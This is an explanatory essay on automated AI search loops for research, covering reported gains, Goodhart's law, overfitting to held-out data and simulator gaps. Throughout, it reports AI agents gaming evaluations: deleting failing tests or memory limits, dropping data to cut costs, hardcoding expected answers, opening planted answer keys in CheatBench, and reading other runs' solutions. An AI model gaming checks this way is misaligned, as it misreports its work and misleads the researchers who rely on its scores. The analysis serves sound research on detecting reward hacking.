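Some of the reported gains are hard to reconcile with the repeated runs. For spot instances in one region, the summary lists an average gain of 7% and a maximum of 16%, which are the October figures from a 400-iteration OpenEvolve run. With 100 iterations, the policies from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve cost more on average than the human-designed one. Only GEPA's policies beat it, by 6% with Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% with GPT-5. The 6% matches the detailed account of this case in the December paper, so it is the better figure to quote, along with the other two tools' worse results.

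For several regions, Cheng and colleagues report a gain of 35% in their introduction, 26% in the summary and 17% in the detailed account. The average costs from the repeated runs are 12% to 14% below the baseline. The 17% comes from OpenEvolve with GPT-5, whose average cost was 81.47 against 92.33 for the baseline, a gain of about 12%. The standard deviation across the three runs was only 0.05, so a lucky run doesn't explain the difference. The loop clearly helped, but by roughly half the gain reported in the summary.

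The multi-agent task, which aimed to improve a group of AI agents that write software together, is more serious because the direction of the result changes. In an earlier set of experiments, the share of programs the agents completed successfully rose from 40% to 47%, which is the 7% in the summary, and another variant reached 53%. In the repeated runs, the human-designed system scored 0.380 and the six averages lay between 0.188 and 0.333, so on average using the loop made the agents worse. The best combination varied a lot between runs, however, so one of its runs may well have beaten the human-designed system.

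The 13-fold speed-up in load balancing also seems to come from an unusually good run. Cheng and colleagues credit it to OpenEvolve in their introduction and to ShinkaEvolve in the case study, and say elsewhere that a technique found by GEPA contributed to it. ShinkaEvolve averaged below the human baseline on this task with both models.

Averages are arguably too strict a test, because a researcher needs only one good program and, at $15 a run, can afford to try several times and keep the best. The cost of that program then includes every attempt, and its score probably overstates how good it is, because the researcher picked it for scoring high. Testing it on a fresh set of workloads would show how much of the gain was luck.

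### What the researcher supplies

The loop automates the search, but its result depends heavily on the information the researcher provides. Cheng and colleagues recommend a prompt with three parts: the problem, the criteria for judging a solution, and the technical context, such as the functions the program may call. Missing details were a major source of failed programs.

The choice of functions affects what kind of improvement the search finds. In load balancing, a library of fast ready-made operations led to easy speed-ups but few new ideas for the algorithm. In Cloudcast, the model spent its attempts adjusting irrelevant details when the prompt exposed the simulator's inner workings, and a simpler interface worked better.

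Choosing a starting program involves a similar trade-off. For spot instances in one region, the search did better starting from a simple greedy policy than from the best published one, which seemed to limit it to small variations. For reordering tables, the search got stuck when it started from a very simple program and did better from the published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting from three to five different programs. In one test on the table task, a search whose islands all started from the published algorithm never scored above 0.74, while one with varied starting programs reached 0.7755.

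The researcher also decides how to combine several goals into one score. In the table task, a language model reads a table row by row and can reuse earlier work when a row begins with the same text as the last one. A good order increases the hit rate H, the share of the text for which this is possible, but working out that order takes time t. The December score was

0.95 × H + 0.05 × 1/(1 + t),

while Cheng and colleagues had used weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in October. Suppose a new program cuts t from 3 to 1, which raises 1/(1 + t) from 0.25 to 0.5. With equal weights, that is worth as much as a rise of 25 percentage points in the hit rate. With the later weights, it is worth about 1.3 points. The two scores could therefore favour quite different programs, and the researchers admit that they struggled to choose such weights for load balancing.

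A hint can restart a stalled search. With a general prompt, the search stopped improving after 12 iterations in load balancing and 8 in Cloudcast. Cheng and colleagues then suggested proportional allocation for load balancing, which raised the score by 28%, and a shared route for Cloudcast, which raised it by 48%. Searches that continued without a hint made no further progress. In transaction scheduling, however, a hint to process transactions in batches led the search to worse designs. Cheng and colleagues advise starting without hints and adding them when the score stops improving.

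Hints help less on an open problem, where nobody knows which hint is right. Their use also weakens the paper's claim that language models bring in ideas from distant fields. The main example is a load balancer that uses Alexander Hamilton's method for dividing seats in Congress among the states. In the experiment with hints, the model found that method after a person had suggested proportional allocation.

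Finally, the researcher chooses how much feedback the evaluator returns. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels on the task with spot instances in one region:

| Feedback after each attempt | Cost reduction |
|---|---:|
| Minimal: total cost only | 7.7% |
| Moderate: the five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed: several measures for every workload | 10.2% |

They suggest that a total doesn't show the model what to fix, while a full breakdown encourages it to fit the particular workloads in the test. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They don't report how much results varied between runs for this comparison, and in the main experiments the standard deviation on the same task was as high as 5 on a cost of about 105, so the gap between moderate and detailed feedback could easily be due to chance.

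Failed programs can be useful feedback too. In the table task, one candidate hit the 600-second time limit. The model repaired it in a step the researchers had added for such failures. The repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of that run.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

A search loop can be simple. In *Autoresearch*, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent improves the training of a small language model on a single GPU. The Garry's List article *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes three files that matter: a fixed file, the training code that the agent edits, and a page of plain-text instructions that the person edits. The training code is only about 630 lines long.

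The agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. If L is the model's total prediction loss on that text, in the natural-logarithm units that training code normally uses, then

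bits per byte = L ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2).

A lower loss per byte of text is better. Models read text in chunks called tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so loss per token would not be comparable between designs. Dividing by bytes removes this problem and lets the agent change the vocabulary too.

The fixed training time makes very different changes comparable, because larger models train for no longer than smaller ones. It also limits what the agent can find. A design that learns slowly but ends up better after a day of training will be rejected, and the best settings for one GPU may not be the best for another. The rule for keeping changes is stricter than in the tools that Cheng and colleagues tested, so an idea like the zigzag pattern, which needed several further changes before it improved results, would probably be discarded.

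*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to Karpathy's larger nanochat project in 12 hours and improved its validation loss without slowing training. The number of changes does not show how large the improvement was. With a hundred experiments a night on the same validation text, some small gains will be luck, so a researcher would want to retrain the final version several times before relying on it.

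### AutoSOTA, which starts from a published paper

Autoresearch begins with code that already runs and a metric that someone has already chosen. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to automate that setup as well. The system takes a published AI paper, finds its code and data, reproduces its main result and then tries to beat it. The papers came from eight conferences in 2025, and Li, Shao and colleagues kept those that proposed a new method, had usable public code and were not too expensive to run.

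Eight agents share the work. Two prepare the task by collecting the code, datasets and models and working out which number in the paper to beat. Three get the experiment running. One of these sets up the software, one repairs errors using a record of earlier fixes, and one watches for signs that the others are repeating steps without making progress. The remaining three propose improvements, manage the search and check that each proposal is legitimate.

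Before changing anything, the system runs the original code to measure its own baseline, because published results often come out differently on another machine. It then writes a list of at least ten ideas, ranging from a new parameter value to a redesign of part of the method. The supervising agent rejects any idea that would change the evaluation, move data between the training and test sets, or otherwise make the comparison unfair. In each iteration, the system saves the code, tries one idea, runs the evaluation and records the result. If the change breaks the program and the system can't repair it, the system restores the saved version.

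Agents in such loops tend to drift into adjusting parameters. To counter this, AutoSOTA requires a structural change after three iterations in a row that only adjusted parameters. The agent then has up to five more iterations to make that change work before it returns to the earlier best version. This gives ideas that are slow to show results a chance they don't get in autoresearch.

Li, Shao and colleagues report that the system improved on the original method for 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average, in about five hours per paper. They call the results new state-of-the-art models, but they compared each one with the method in its paper, which other researchers may have beaten since. The same evaluation guides the search and supplies the final score, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several noisy results. The supervising agent's rules don't prevent this. Testing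 on data that the search never used would show how much of the 10% is real.

### When a search loop is likely to work

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their case studies that a problem should meet three conditions to suit automated search: small, isolated code changes are enough to improve the solution, the evaluation is reliable, and the evaluation is fast and cheap to run.

Schedulers, load balancers and cache managers meet the first condition because a small piece of code controls their main decisions. A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement is much harder, because a change in one part usually requires matching changes elsewhere. AutoSOTA works on whole repositories, so this limit may be loosening as agents improve.

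A reliable evaluation has to establish that a program is better and that it still does the same job. The second requirement is easy to check for a load balancer, which only has to send each request to some copy of the right service. But no general method can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite of a database query always returns the same answer as the original. Random variation also makes evaluations less reliable. In the congestion task, the simulated traffic started at slightly different times in each run, and GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of the proposed programs, partly because of this noise. Cheng and colleagues recommend evaluating each candidate several times and using the median.

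The time each evaluation takes matters because the loop runs so many of them. A thousand evaluations take about 17 hours at one minute each, but 250 days at six hours each. Researchers can save time by screening candidates with a rough model, testing the survivors in a detailed simulator and running only the best on the real system. They don't need a search loop if a standard solver can handle the problem directly.

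These conditions explain some results better than others. The multi-agent task had a weak evaluator, which was a language model that counted the agents' mistakes. In one run, the search improved the score by removing the agent that checked the work. Cloudcast had a small piece of code to change, a clear measure of cost and a simulator that allowed 100 iterations in an hour, but the loop still did not beat the published algorithm.

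## How a score comes apart from the goal it stands for

A search loop keeps the candidates with the highest scores, whatever the reason for those scores. A program may score well because it is good, because it was lucky, or because the evaluator has a gap. Goodhart's law covers the cases where a high score doesn't reflect a good program, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into four forms. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one form often does nothing for another.

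### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose a researcher times a hundred versions of a sorting program once each on a shared server and picks the fastest. The winner is probably a good program, but it probably also ran when the server was less busy, so it will tend to look slower when the researcher times it again.

In the extremal form, the score tracks the goal for ordinary programs but not for extreme ones. Among network protocols in normal use, shorter queues usually go with faster delivery, but a protocol that sends almost nothing has the shortest queues and delivers almost no data.

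In the causal form, a measure and a goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Projects with many code review comments might have fewer bugs because careful teams write more comments and make fewer mistakes. An agent that adds a comment to every review would raise the count without removing any bugs.

The adversarial form requires another party that benefits from a high score and acts to get one. Manheim and Garrabrant were thinking of agents with their own goals, but a coding agent told to make the tests pass can do the same damage without malice. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

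Repeating the measurement would expose the lucky sorting program. It would not expose the idle protocol, which has a short queue every time.

### The best of a hundred noisy candidates

A simple model shows how much selection inflates a score. Each candidate has a true value V, and the evaluator reports

S = V + N,

where N is noise. V and N are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score S then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 3.5.

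Half the variance in the scores is noise, so on average half of any given score is noise too:

expected V given S = S × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = S ÷ 2.

The winner's true value is therefore about 1.8. That is much better than the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random, but a researcher who reports 3.5 is claiming about twice the real gain. With 1,000 candidates, the best score rises to 4.6 and the winner's true value to 2.3, so the longer search finds a better program, but the score overstates that program's value by more.

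Averaging four measurements of each candidate cuts the noise variance to a quarter. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 2.8 and has a true value of about 2.2. If the researcher instead uses the same 400 measurements on 400 different candidates, the winner scores 4.2 and has a true value of 2.1. The two winning programs are about equally good, but repeated measurement gives a score much closer to the true value. The researcher can get an unbiased figure with fewer measurements by measuring the winner again and reporting only the new result.

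Noise can be much larger than in this model. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a search loop to improve reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the same evolved algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The paper reports the average, 964.7, as a 141-fold improvement on the original algorithm's average of 6.8, although two of the three runs scored below 6.8.

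Their system saves compute by giving longer runs and more seeds only to promising candidates. Each candidate first gets a short training run with one seed. The better ones get longer runs with two seeds, and the best five get full runs with three. For 230 candidates, this took about 87 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 1,330. The final scores are more reliable than the early ones, but the system uses the same full runs to pick the winner and to report its score, so the reported score is still somewhat inflated.

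### When one candidate exploits the evaluator

Now suppose that one candidate in a hundred exploits the evaluator. It scores 10 although it is worth 0. The chance that a search with 100 candidates includes at least one of these is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An ordinary candidate will almost never score 10, so the exploit wins whenever there is one.

| Candidates | Winner's true value, no exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average true value, exploits possible |
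|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A longer search always improves the result when there are no exploits, but when there are, it helps only up to about 25 candidates and then makes the result worse. A real search loop could do even worse, because it builds new candidates from old ones that scored high and so passes exploits on to them.

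Cheng and colleagues found several exploits in their systems case studies. In load balancing, a candidate achieved an even load by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In Cloudcast, a candidate cut the cost of copying data between cloud regions by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The loop's legitimate strategy had saved only 31%, so a 90% saving should make a researcher suspicious. In a task that placed models on shared GPUs, a candidate deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued.

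Simple checks would have caught these failures, but somebody had to think of the checks first, and few engineers would expect a colleague to submit a transfer program that drops data.

One fix is to add the missing requirement to the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues required every expert to have at least one copy. Each such rule closes one gap, which researchers often discover only after a candidate has used it.

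Another repair is to restrict what the model can edit. In the Cloudcast and GPU cases, the model could rewrite the whole file, including parts it had no reason to change. Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot. If the model can edit only a marked section, the memory limit can be placed outside that section. The restriction also rules out some good ideas that need a different program structure, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Restricted edits would probably not have prevented the load-balancing exploit, because deciding how to treat each expert was part of the algorithm the model had to write.

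Cheng and colleagues also recommend using several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, along with tests designed to provoke failures. The way the evaluator combines these signals can change which planner wins. Suppose it gives equal weight to the share of data delivered and the share of cost saved. A planner that delivers all the data and saves 31% scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.655. It loses to a planner that delivers 70% of the data and saves 90%, which scores 0.80. If the evaluator instead requires complete delivery, the second planner is ruled out however much it saves.

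They prefer to give invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because a broken program may contain a useful idea. A researcher can do this during the search and still insist that the final program meet every requirement.

### How often agents cheat when they can

The rate of one exploit in a hundred was an assumption. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current agents take planted opportunities to cheat. Each task makes clear, usually through its context, that the agent should do the work itself, but the environment contains a clue that leads to something like a reference answer. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to use what it leads to does, even if the attempt fails.

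The benchmark has ten categories. In the software engineering category, the agent has to fix a bug in a code repository, and it cheats if it looks for the existing fix. In the mathematical research category, it has to prove a conjecture independently, and it cheats if it opens a planted archive containing a claimed proof.

| Agent's model | Overall | Software engineering | Mathematical research |
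|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 98% |

The overall figure gives each category equal weight. One category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, so the figure is not quite a share of runs. For a researcher choosing an agent, the differences between categories matter more than the overall figure. For example, GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks but opened the proof archive in 95% of the mathematical ones.

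These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent cheats in ordinary research, where an answer key is not usually available. They also depend on the software around the model. Muse Spark's average rate, excluding the category on opinions, was 41.6% with Meta's own coding tool and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

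Telling agents not to cheat does not work reliably. Reminders lowered the rate of cheating in some cases, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being told to submit its own work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data of machine learning tasks. Agents used the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and telling agents not to made little difference. Using the shortcuts broke no stated rule, so the figure measures something closer to poor scientific judgement than to disobedience.

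Other tests give much lower rates. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers multi-step tasks with tools, the rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The tests differ in their tasks, models and definitions, so no single cheating rate can be used in a calculation like the one above. Researchers have to check their own loop for exploits, usually by reading transcripts as well as scores.

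A result can depend heavily on how researchers count runs in which the model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR tried to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and an order of magnitude higher when it counted cheating as success. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley achieved near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any of the tasks, according to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*.

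### An agent that never questioned its metric

A scoring method can be impossible to tamper with and still measure the wrong thing. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that scoring should capture the evaluator's intent as well as resist gaming.

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem during the twelve weeks of autoresearch on Amazon's book recommendations described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, which included more than 220 experiments on two systems. In both systems, the agent could read the evaluator's output but couldn't change its code.

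One system gives each book a series of codes, a little like a library shelf mark. Books with the same first code belong to one broad group, and books that also share the second code belong to a narrower group within it. The team measured how similar the books in each group were:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3.

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities within groups at the first three levels. The broadest groups count most because customers would use them most.

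The agent found that it could raise coherence by adding more codes. More codes make smaller groups, and the books in a small group tend to be more alike. At the deeper levels, however, many groups shrank to a single book, which made them useless for browsing. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since splitting a large mixed group usually improves it, but splitting it into single books does not.

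Chandran and colleagues responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the groups were. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre and group size at the same time, and it kept working towards them without checking whether they could be met. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted, and a person designed a step outside the model to deal with the problem. So many failures make a conflict likely but don't prove it, because a different kind of model might have met all three targets.

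The best coherence score was 0.735, 2.1 times the hand-tuned version's 0.348. It is unclear how much of this gain made the groups more useful. The first jump, to 0.691, came from several changes that the team kept in later runs, including a larger set of codes.

Chandran and colleagues call this failure "metric fixation". They argue that it couldn't occur in their other system because that system had only one metric, which measured how often a book's six closest matches included the customer's next purchase. A single metric seems more likely to hide the problem than to prevent it. Recommending the next volume of a series could raise this figure even if the customer would have bought the book anyway. Neither system's metric had yet been validated against customer outcomes, although online trials were under way.

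The reported gain on this second system, 1.82 times the hand-tuned baseline, is also partly a selection effect, because it comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 1.63 times the baseline.

The same system's agent once did more than try to improve its score. During an unrelated experiment, it noticed that only about 17% of the books had the purchase data the method needed. It wrote a fallback that used the text features of the remaining books, although nobody had asked for one and it didn't improve the metric. The agent could do this because its instructions included statistics about the data. Chandran and colleagues also tried to counter metric fixation with more information by reporting several metrics and explaining why each mattered. Together with human checks between runs, this made the problem easier for people to spot, but the agent still never questioned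 the metric.

### Memorised answers in the Quran recitation study

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compares how two agents behave when they can raise a score by memorising answers. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. A program receives an automatic transcript of a recording, identifies the verses and divides the transcript between them. It should reject any recording that is not a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.

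Claude Code and Codex each had three runs, each limited to one hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the agents worked on the same 258 recordings that determined their score. In the second, they worked on 151 of them, and the researchers held out the other 107 from the search loop and used them only to check the result.

| Result (average unless stated) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
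| First study: error score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers written into the code | 0 in every run | 19 to 41 per run |
| Second study: held-out error score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: same, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

In the first study, both agents found the same general algorithm, and after 13 experiments Codex was only moderately ahead of Claude Code. Claude Code then stopped, while Codex went on to write special cases, including one that matched a single garbled transcript to its correct verse. By the end, Codex appeared to be about ten times better. The loop's error reports printed the expected answers, which made the special cases easy to write, and the instructions didn't forbid them.

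For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the answers from the error reports and told both agents about the held-out recordings. They also isolated the runs from one another, because one agent had read another run's unfinished solution through a shared version history and others had saved notes for future runs. After these changes, neither agent wrote memorised verse numbers into its code.

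The researchers changed four things at once, as they acknowledge elsewhere, so the study can't support their conclusion that this was due to the paragraph telling the agents about the held-out data. Removing the answers from the error reports may have mattered more.

The held-out results also went against the researchers' expectations. When rejection errors were set aside, Codex's programs did better on new recordings than Claude Code's, so optimising hard for the score had not damaged the underlying algorithm. Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns "metric-maximizer" and "generalizer", but caution that three runs on one task don't establish lasting traits of either agent.

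Codex's worse total came from a single mistake. Only two held-out recordings were not recitations, so wrongly accepting one added 0.5 to that run's score. Having so few of these recordings also inflates the comparison with the app's old, hand-built program, which scored 0.760 against 0.079 for the best new one. One recording accounts for 0.5 of that difference. Without rejection errors, the scores are 0.26 and 0.079, so the improvement is a little over threefold rather than nearly tenfold.

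Both agents independently flagged the same recording as probably mislabelled and did not fit their programs to it. The researchers checked the recording and found that it was mislabelled. So agents can flag an individual wrong label in the data, even though Amazon's agent never flagged the metric as a whole.

### Why held-out data wears out

Even in the second study, the researchers used the held-out recordings not only to check the final programs but also to choose which one to put into the app and to try out combinations of the two agents' programs. The winner's score of 0.079 is therefore probably slightly better than it would be on new recordings. This effect is small after a few such decisions but can grow when a search loop makes hundreds.

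The loop in autoresearch chooses changes by their validation score, so after a hundred experiments the code has adapted to the validation data. This happens even though the model never trains on that data, which is why people often describe the score as held-out.

The error depends on how the researcher uses the scores. On n examples, the measured accuracy of one fixed program is typically off by on the order of 1/√n. If the researcher fixes k programs in advance and tests them all, the largest error grows slowly with k, roughly as √(log k ÷ n). If each new program can depend on earlier scores (adaptive querying), the error can grow as √(k ÷ n).

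An extreme example shows where the faster growth comes from. A test has 500 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were set by coin flips, so no program can expect to get more than 50% right on new questions. An agent submits 100 programs that guess at random. Most score within a few points of 50%, and the best scores about 56%.

The agent now reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%. This raises the programs' average score to about 51.8%, but only on these 500 questions. The agent then combines all 100 programs by majority vote. Because each program adds a little information about the answer key, the combined program gets about 64% of these questions right, but it still gets 50% on new questions.

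For this method, the false gain is approximately 0.3 × √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of queries and n is the number of examples. Quadrupling the queries therefore doubles the false gain, and quadrupling the examples halves it. An ordinary search loop isn't designed to reconstruct the answer key, so it will usually overfit much less. But an agent that combines parts of its highest-scoring programs uses the scores in a similar way.

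### Making held-out data last longer

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed one defence for machine learning competitions. The evaluator reports a new score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the step is 0.05 and the best score is 0.80, a program that scores 0.83 is reported as 0.80. One that scores 0.86 is reported as 0.85, because the evaluator also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the step.

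This defeats the majority-vote trick, since nearly all the random programs get the same reply and the agent can't tell which ones to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), so the bound depends on the number of queries, k, only through its logarithm. However, the loop gets no feedback on small improvements. With 500 yes-or-no questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about two percentage points, so the step has to be larger than that.

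Chandran and colleagues used a similar rule in one of their Amazon systems: a change had to beat the best score by a set margin. This stops the loop from keeping some changes that scored well by luck, but it gives less protection than the Ladder because the loop still recorded every score for the agent, even for rejected changes.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The agent can use a training set freely but can query the held-out set only through a program that works as follows:

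1. The program calculates the score on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the researcher needs new held-out data.

With a threshold of 0.03, for example, the program would normally return 0.90 for scores of 0.90 and 0.89. For scores of 0.95 and 0.84, it would return something near 0.84, which shows the agent that it has overfitted. The program also adds noise to the comparison so that the agent can't learn exactly where the threshold lies. This technique comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing individual records. The program can answer a very large number of queries accurately,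 as long as only a limited number of them overfit.

Both methods work best with many independent examples, and systems studies often have few. Cheng and colleagues had 106 recorded traces of demand and availability for their study of spot instances in several regions. With so few, the simplest option is to set some aside and test on them once, after the search has finished. In their single-region study, the loop used a sample of 30% of the traces, but the final results came from the full set, which presumably included that sample. Reporting results on the other 70% separately would have been a cleaner test.

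Testing on held-out data does not correct a wrong metric. The transfer planner that omits some of the data would be just as cheap on new workloads, and groups containing a single book would look just as coherent in a new catalogue. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests only minimally improved detection of reward hacking in programming tasks, while a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases. To find out whether the metric is wrong, someone has to check what it doesn't measure, such as whether all the data arrived or whether customers can find a book they want.

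## Whether results from simulators and test workloads hold on real systems

Researchers have to choose both a metric and where to measure it. In the spot-instance problem, the search loop measures the right metric, the cost of a job, but only in a simulator and on recorded workloads. The finished program has to run on a real cloud, under demand that isn't in those recordings.

Cheng and colleagues use simulators in most of their case studies because a real system often has too much code for a language model to take in at once, and because a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long tests would take on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Testing a new rule for which data to keep in memory would require recompiling the database (3 minutes), loading the test data (30 minutes) and running the queries (30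 minutes), so hundreds of attempts would take weeks.

Fixed workloads make scores comparable because every candidate runs under the same demand. Using only a few workloads saves time but makes it easier for the search to overfit to them.

### When a simulator's error changes the choice

A simulator is fast because it leaves out details of the real system, so its predictions are nearly always somewhat wrong. It can still be useful for choosing between designs if it is equally wrong about all of them.

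Suppose design A takes 100 milliseconds on the real system and design B takes 110. A simulator that ignores network transfers leaves out 20 milliseconds for each and predicts 80 and 90. Both predictions are too low, but the simulator still ranks A first. Now suppose that B sends much more data than A, so the simulator leaves out 5 milliseconds for A and 30 for B. It predicts 95 and 80, and a search loop would keep B although A is faster.

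If T is a design's real time and e is the simulator's error, the predicted gap between the designs is

(T_B + e_B) − (T_A + e_A) = (T_B − T_A) + (e_B − e_A).

In the first case the errors are equal, so they cancel and the gap stays at 10 milliseconds. In the second they differ by 25 milliseconds, so the gap becomes 10 − 25 = −15 milliseconds and the ranking reverses. Unequal errors do not change the choice if their difference is smaller than the real gap.

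A simulation error that is the same for both designs can still make other conclusions wrong. B is 10% slower than A on the real system but 12.5% slower in the first simulation. With a 95-millisecond limit, both designs pass in that simulation and fail on the real system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) proposes that researchers find out how detailed a model must be for simulation and physical tests to support the same engineering decision, such as choosing between two versions or applying a pass mark.

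Emulator results sometimes match real hardware closely. *EmbedGym* (2026) describes an emulator on which coding agents can test firmware, the software built into devices, without the device itself. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers took one program that had passed in the emulator and one that had failed, and ran both on a physical board. All 30 passing programs worked, and 29 of the 30 failing ones showed the same bug as in the emulator. With a sample of 30, up to about 10% of passing programs could still fail on real boards. The choice of test seems to have mattered more than the emulator. Depending on the chip, 29% to 39% of the programs that passed a test requiring only that they compile failed EmbedGym's checks of how the hardware behaved.

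Other simulators are much less reliable guides. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured how much is lost by trusting a cheap simulator:

regret = best reference score − reference score of the design that the cheap simulator ranks first.

Flynn compared a simpler simulator with a more detailed model on the design of genetic circuits, which are networks of genes that make a cell carry out a logical function. Regret measures how the simulator's chosen design ranks under the detailed model, on a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst. Across 72 comparisons, the average regret was 0.369, and it was zero in only six. For one set of yeast genes, the regret was 0.113 when the goal was a clean signal and 0.801 when the goal was to avoid slowing the cell's growth. The simulator doesn't model the burden on growth at all, so much of the 0.801 comes from measuring a different property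 rather than from measuring the same one badly.

### Searching for inputs on which the evolved program is worse

An evolved program may also do well on the loop's workloads and badly on others. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases with differential testing, running the evolved program and the original human-written one on the same input and comparing what they do. The original serves as the standard, so nobody needs to know the best possible schedule or placement for that input.

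Let t, m and q be the run time, peak memory and solution quality of the human program on some valid input, and t′, m′ and q′ those of the evolved one. The input reveals a weakness if the evolved program fails where the human one succeeds, or if

t′ > F_t × t, or m′ > F_m × m, or q′ < q.

The user chooses the factors F_t and F_m, so the number of time and memory weaknesses depends partly on how much slowdown the user tolerates.

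The search for such inputs goes as follows:

1. A parser extracts the workload settings, such as the number of GPUs, from the evaluator's code.
2. A language model works out which values and combinations are valid. The system tests its answer by running the human program on sample inputs.
3. Four agents, one for each type of weakness, modify inputs to make the evolved program do worse than the human one.
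4. The system records how often each line of the evolved program runs, and favours inputs that make it behave in new ways.
5. Inputs that cause the same kind of weakness through the same function count as one weakness.

The separate agents in step 3 matter because a single agent that had found one crash tended to keep producing variations of it.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to five of the tasks from Cheng and colleagues' case studies. They used three search tools (OpenEvolve and the newer AdaEvolve and Engram) with two models, and tested the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in run time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality. Conventional methods that generate random or modified inputs, given the same six hours, found some crashes but no weaknesses in solution quality.

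One crash occurred in the load balancer for experts. The human-written program hands out copies of experts one at a time, while an evolved version hands them out in batches of 20, taken from a list of the busiest experts. Zhou and colleagues give a valid but unusual-looking example with eight experts and 288 copies. The list then has only eight entries, so the evolved program reads past the end of it and crashes.

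That example points to a limit of the method, which can show that a bad input exists but not how often it would occur in practice. The method also searches only for inputs on which the evolved programs do worse than the human ones. The human programs would presumably lose on many inputs too, since most of the evolved programs had beaten them on the original workloads. The 49 weaknesses are therefore a reason to test evolved programs more widely before using them, but they don't show that the human programs are better overall.

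### How 45 lines became 456

The Prism task is to place language models on shared GPUs so that no GPU comes under too much memory pressure. The human-written program has 45 lines and goes through the models once, putting each on the GPU with the least pressure at that moment. With M models and G GPUs, this takes roughly M × G steps.

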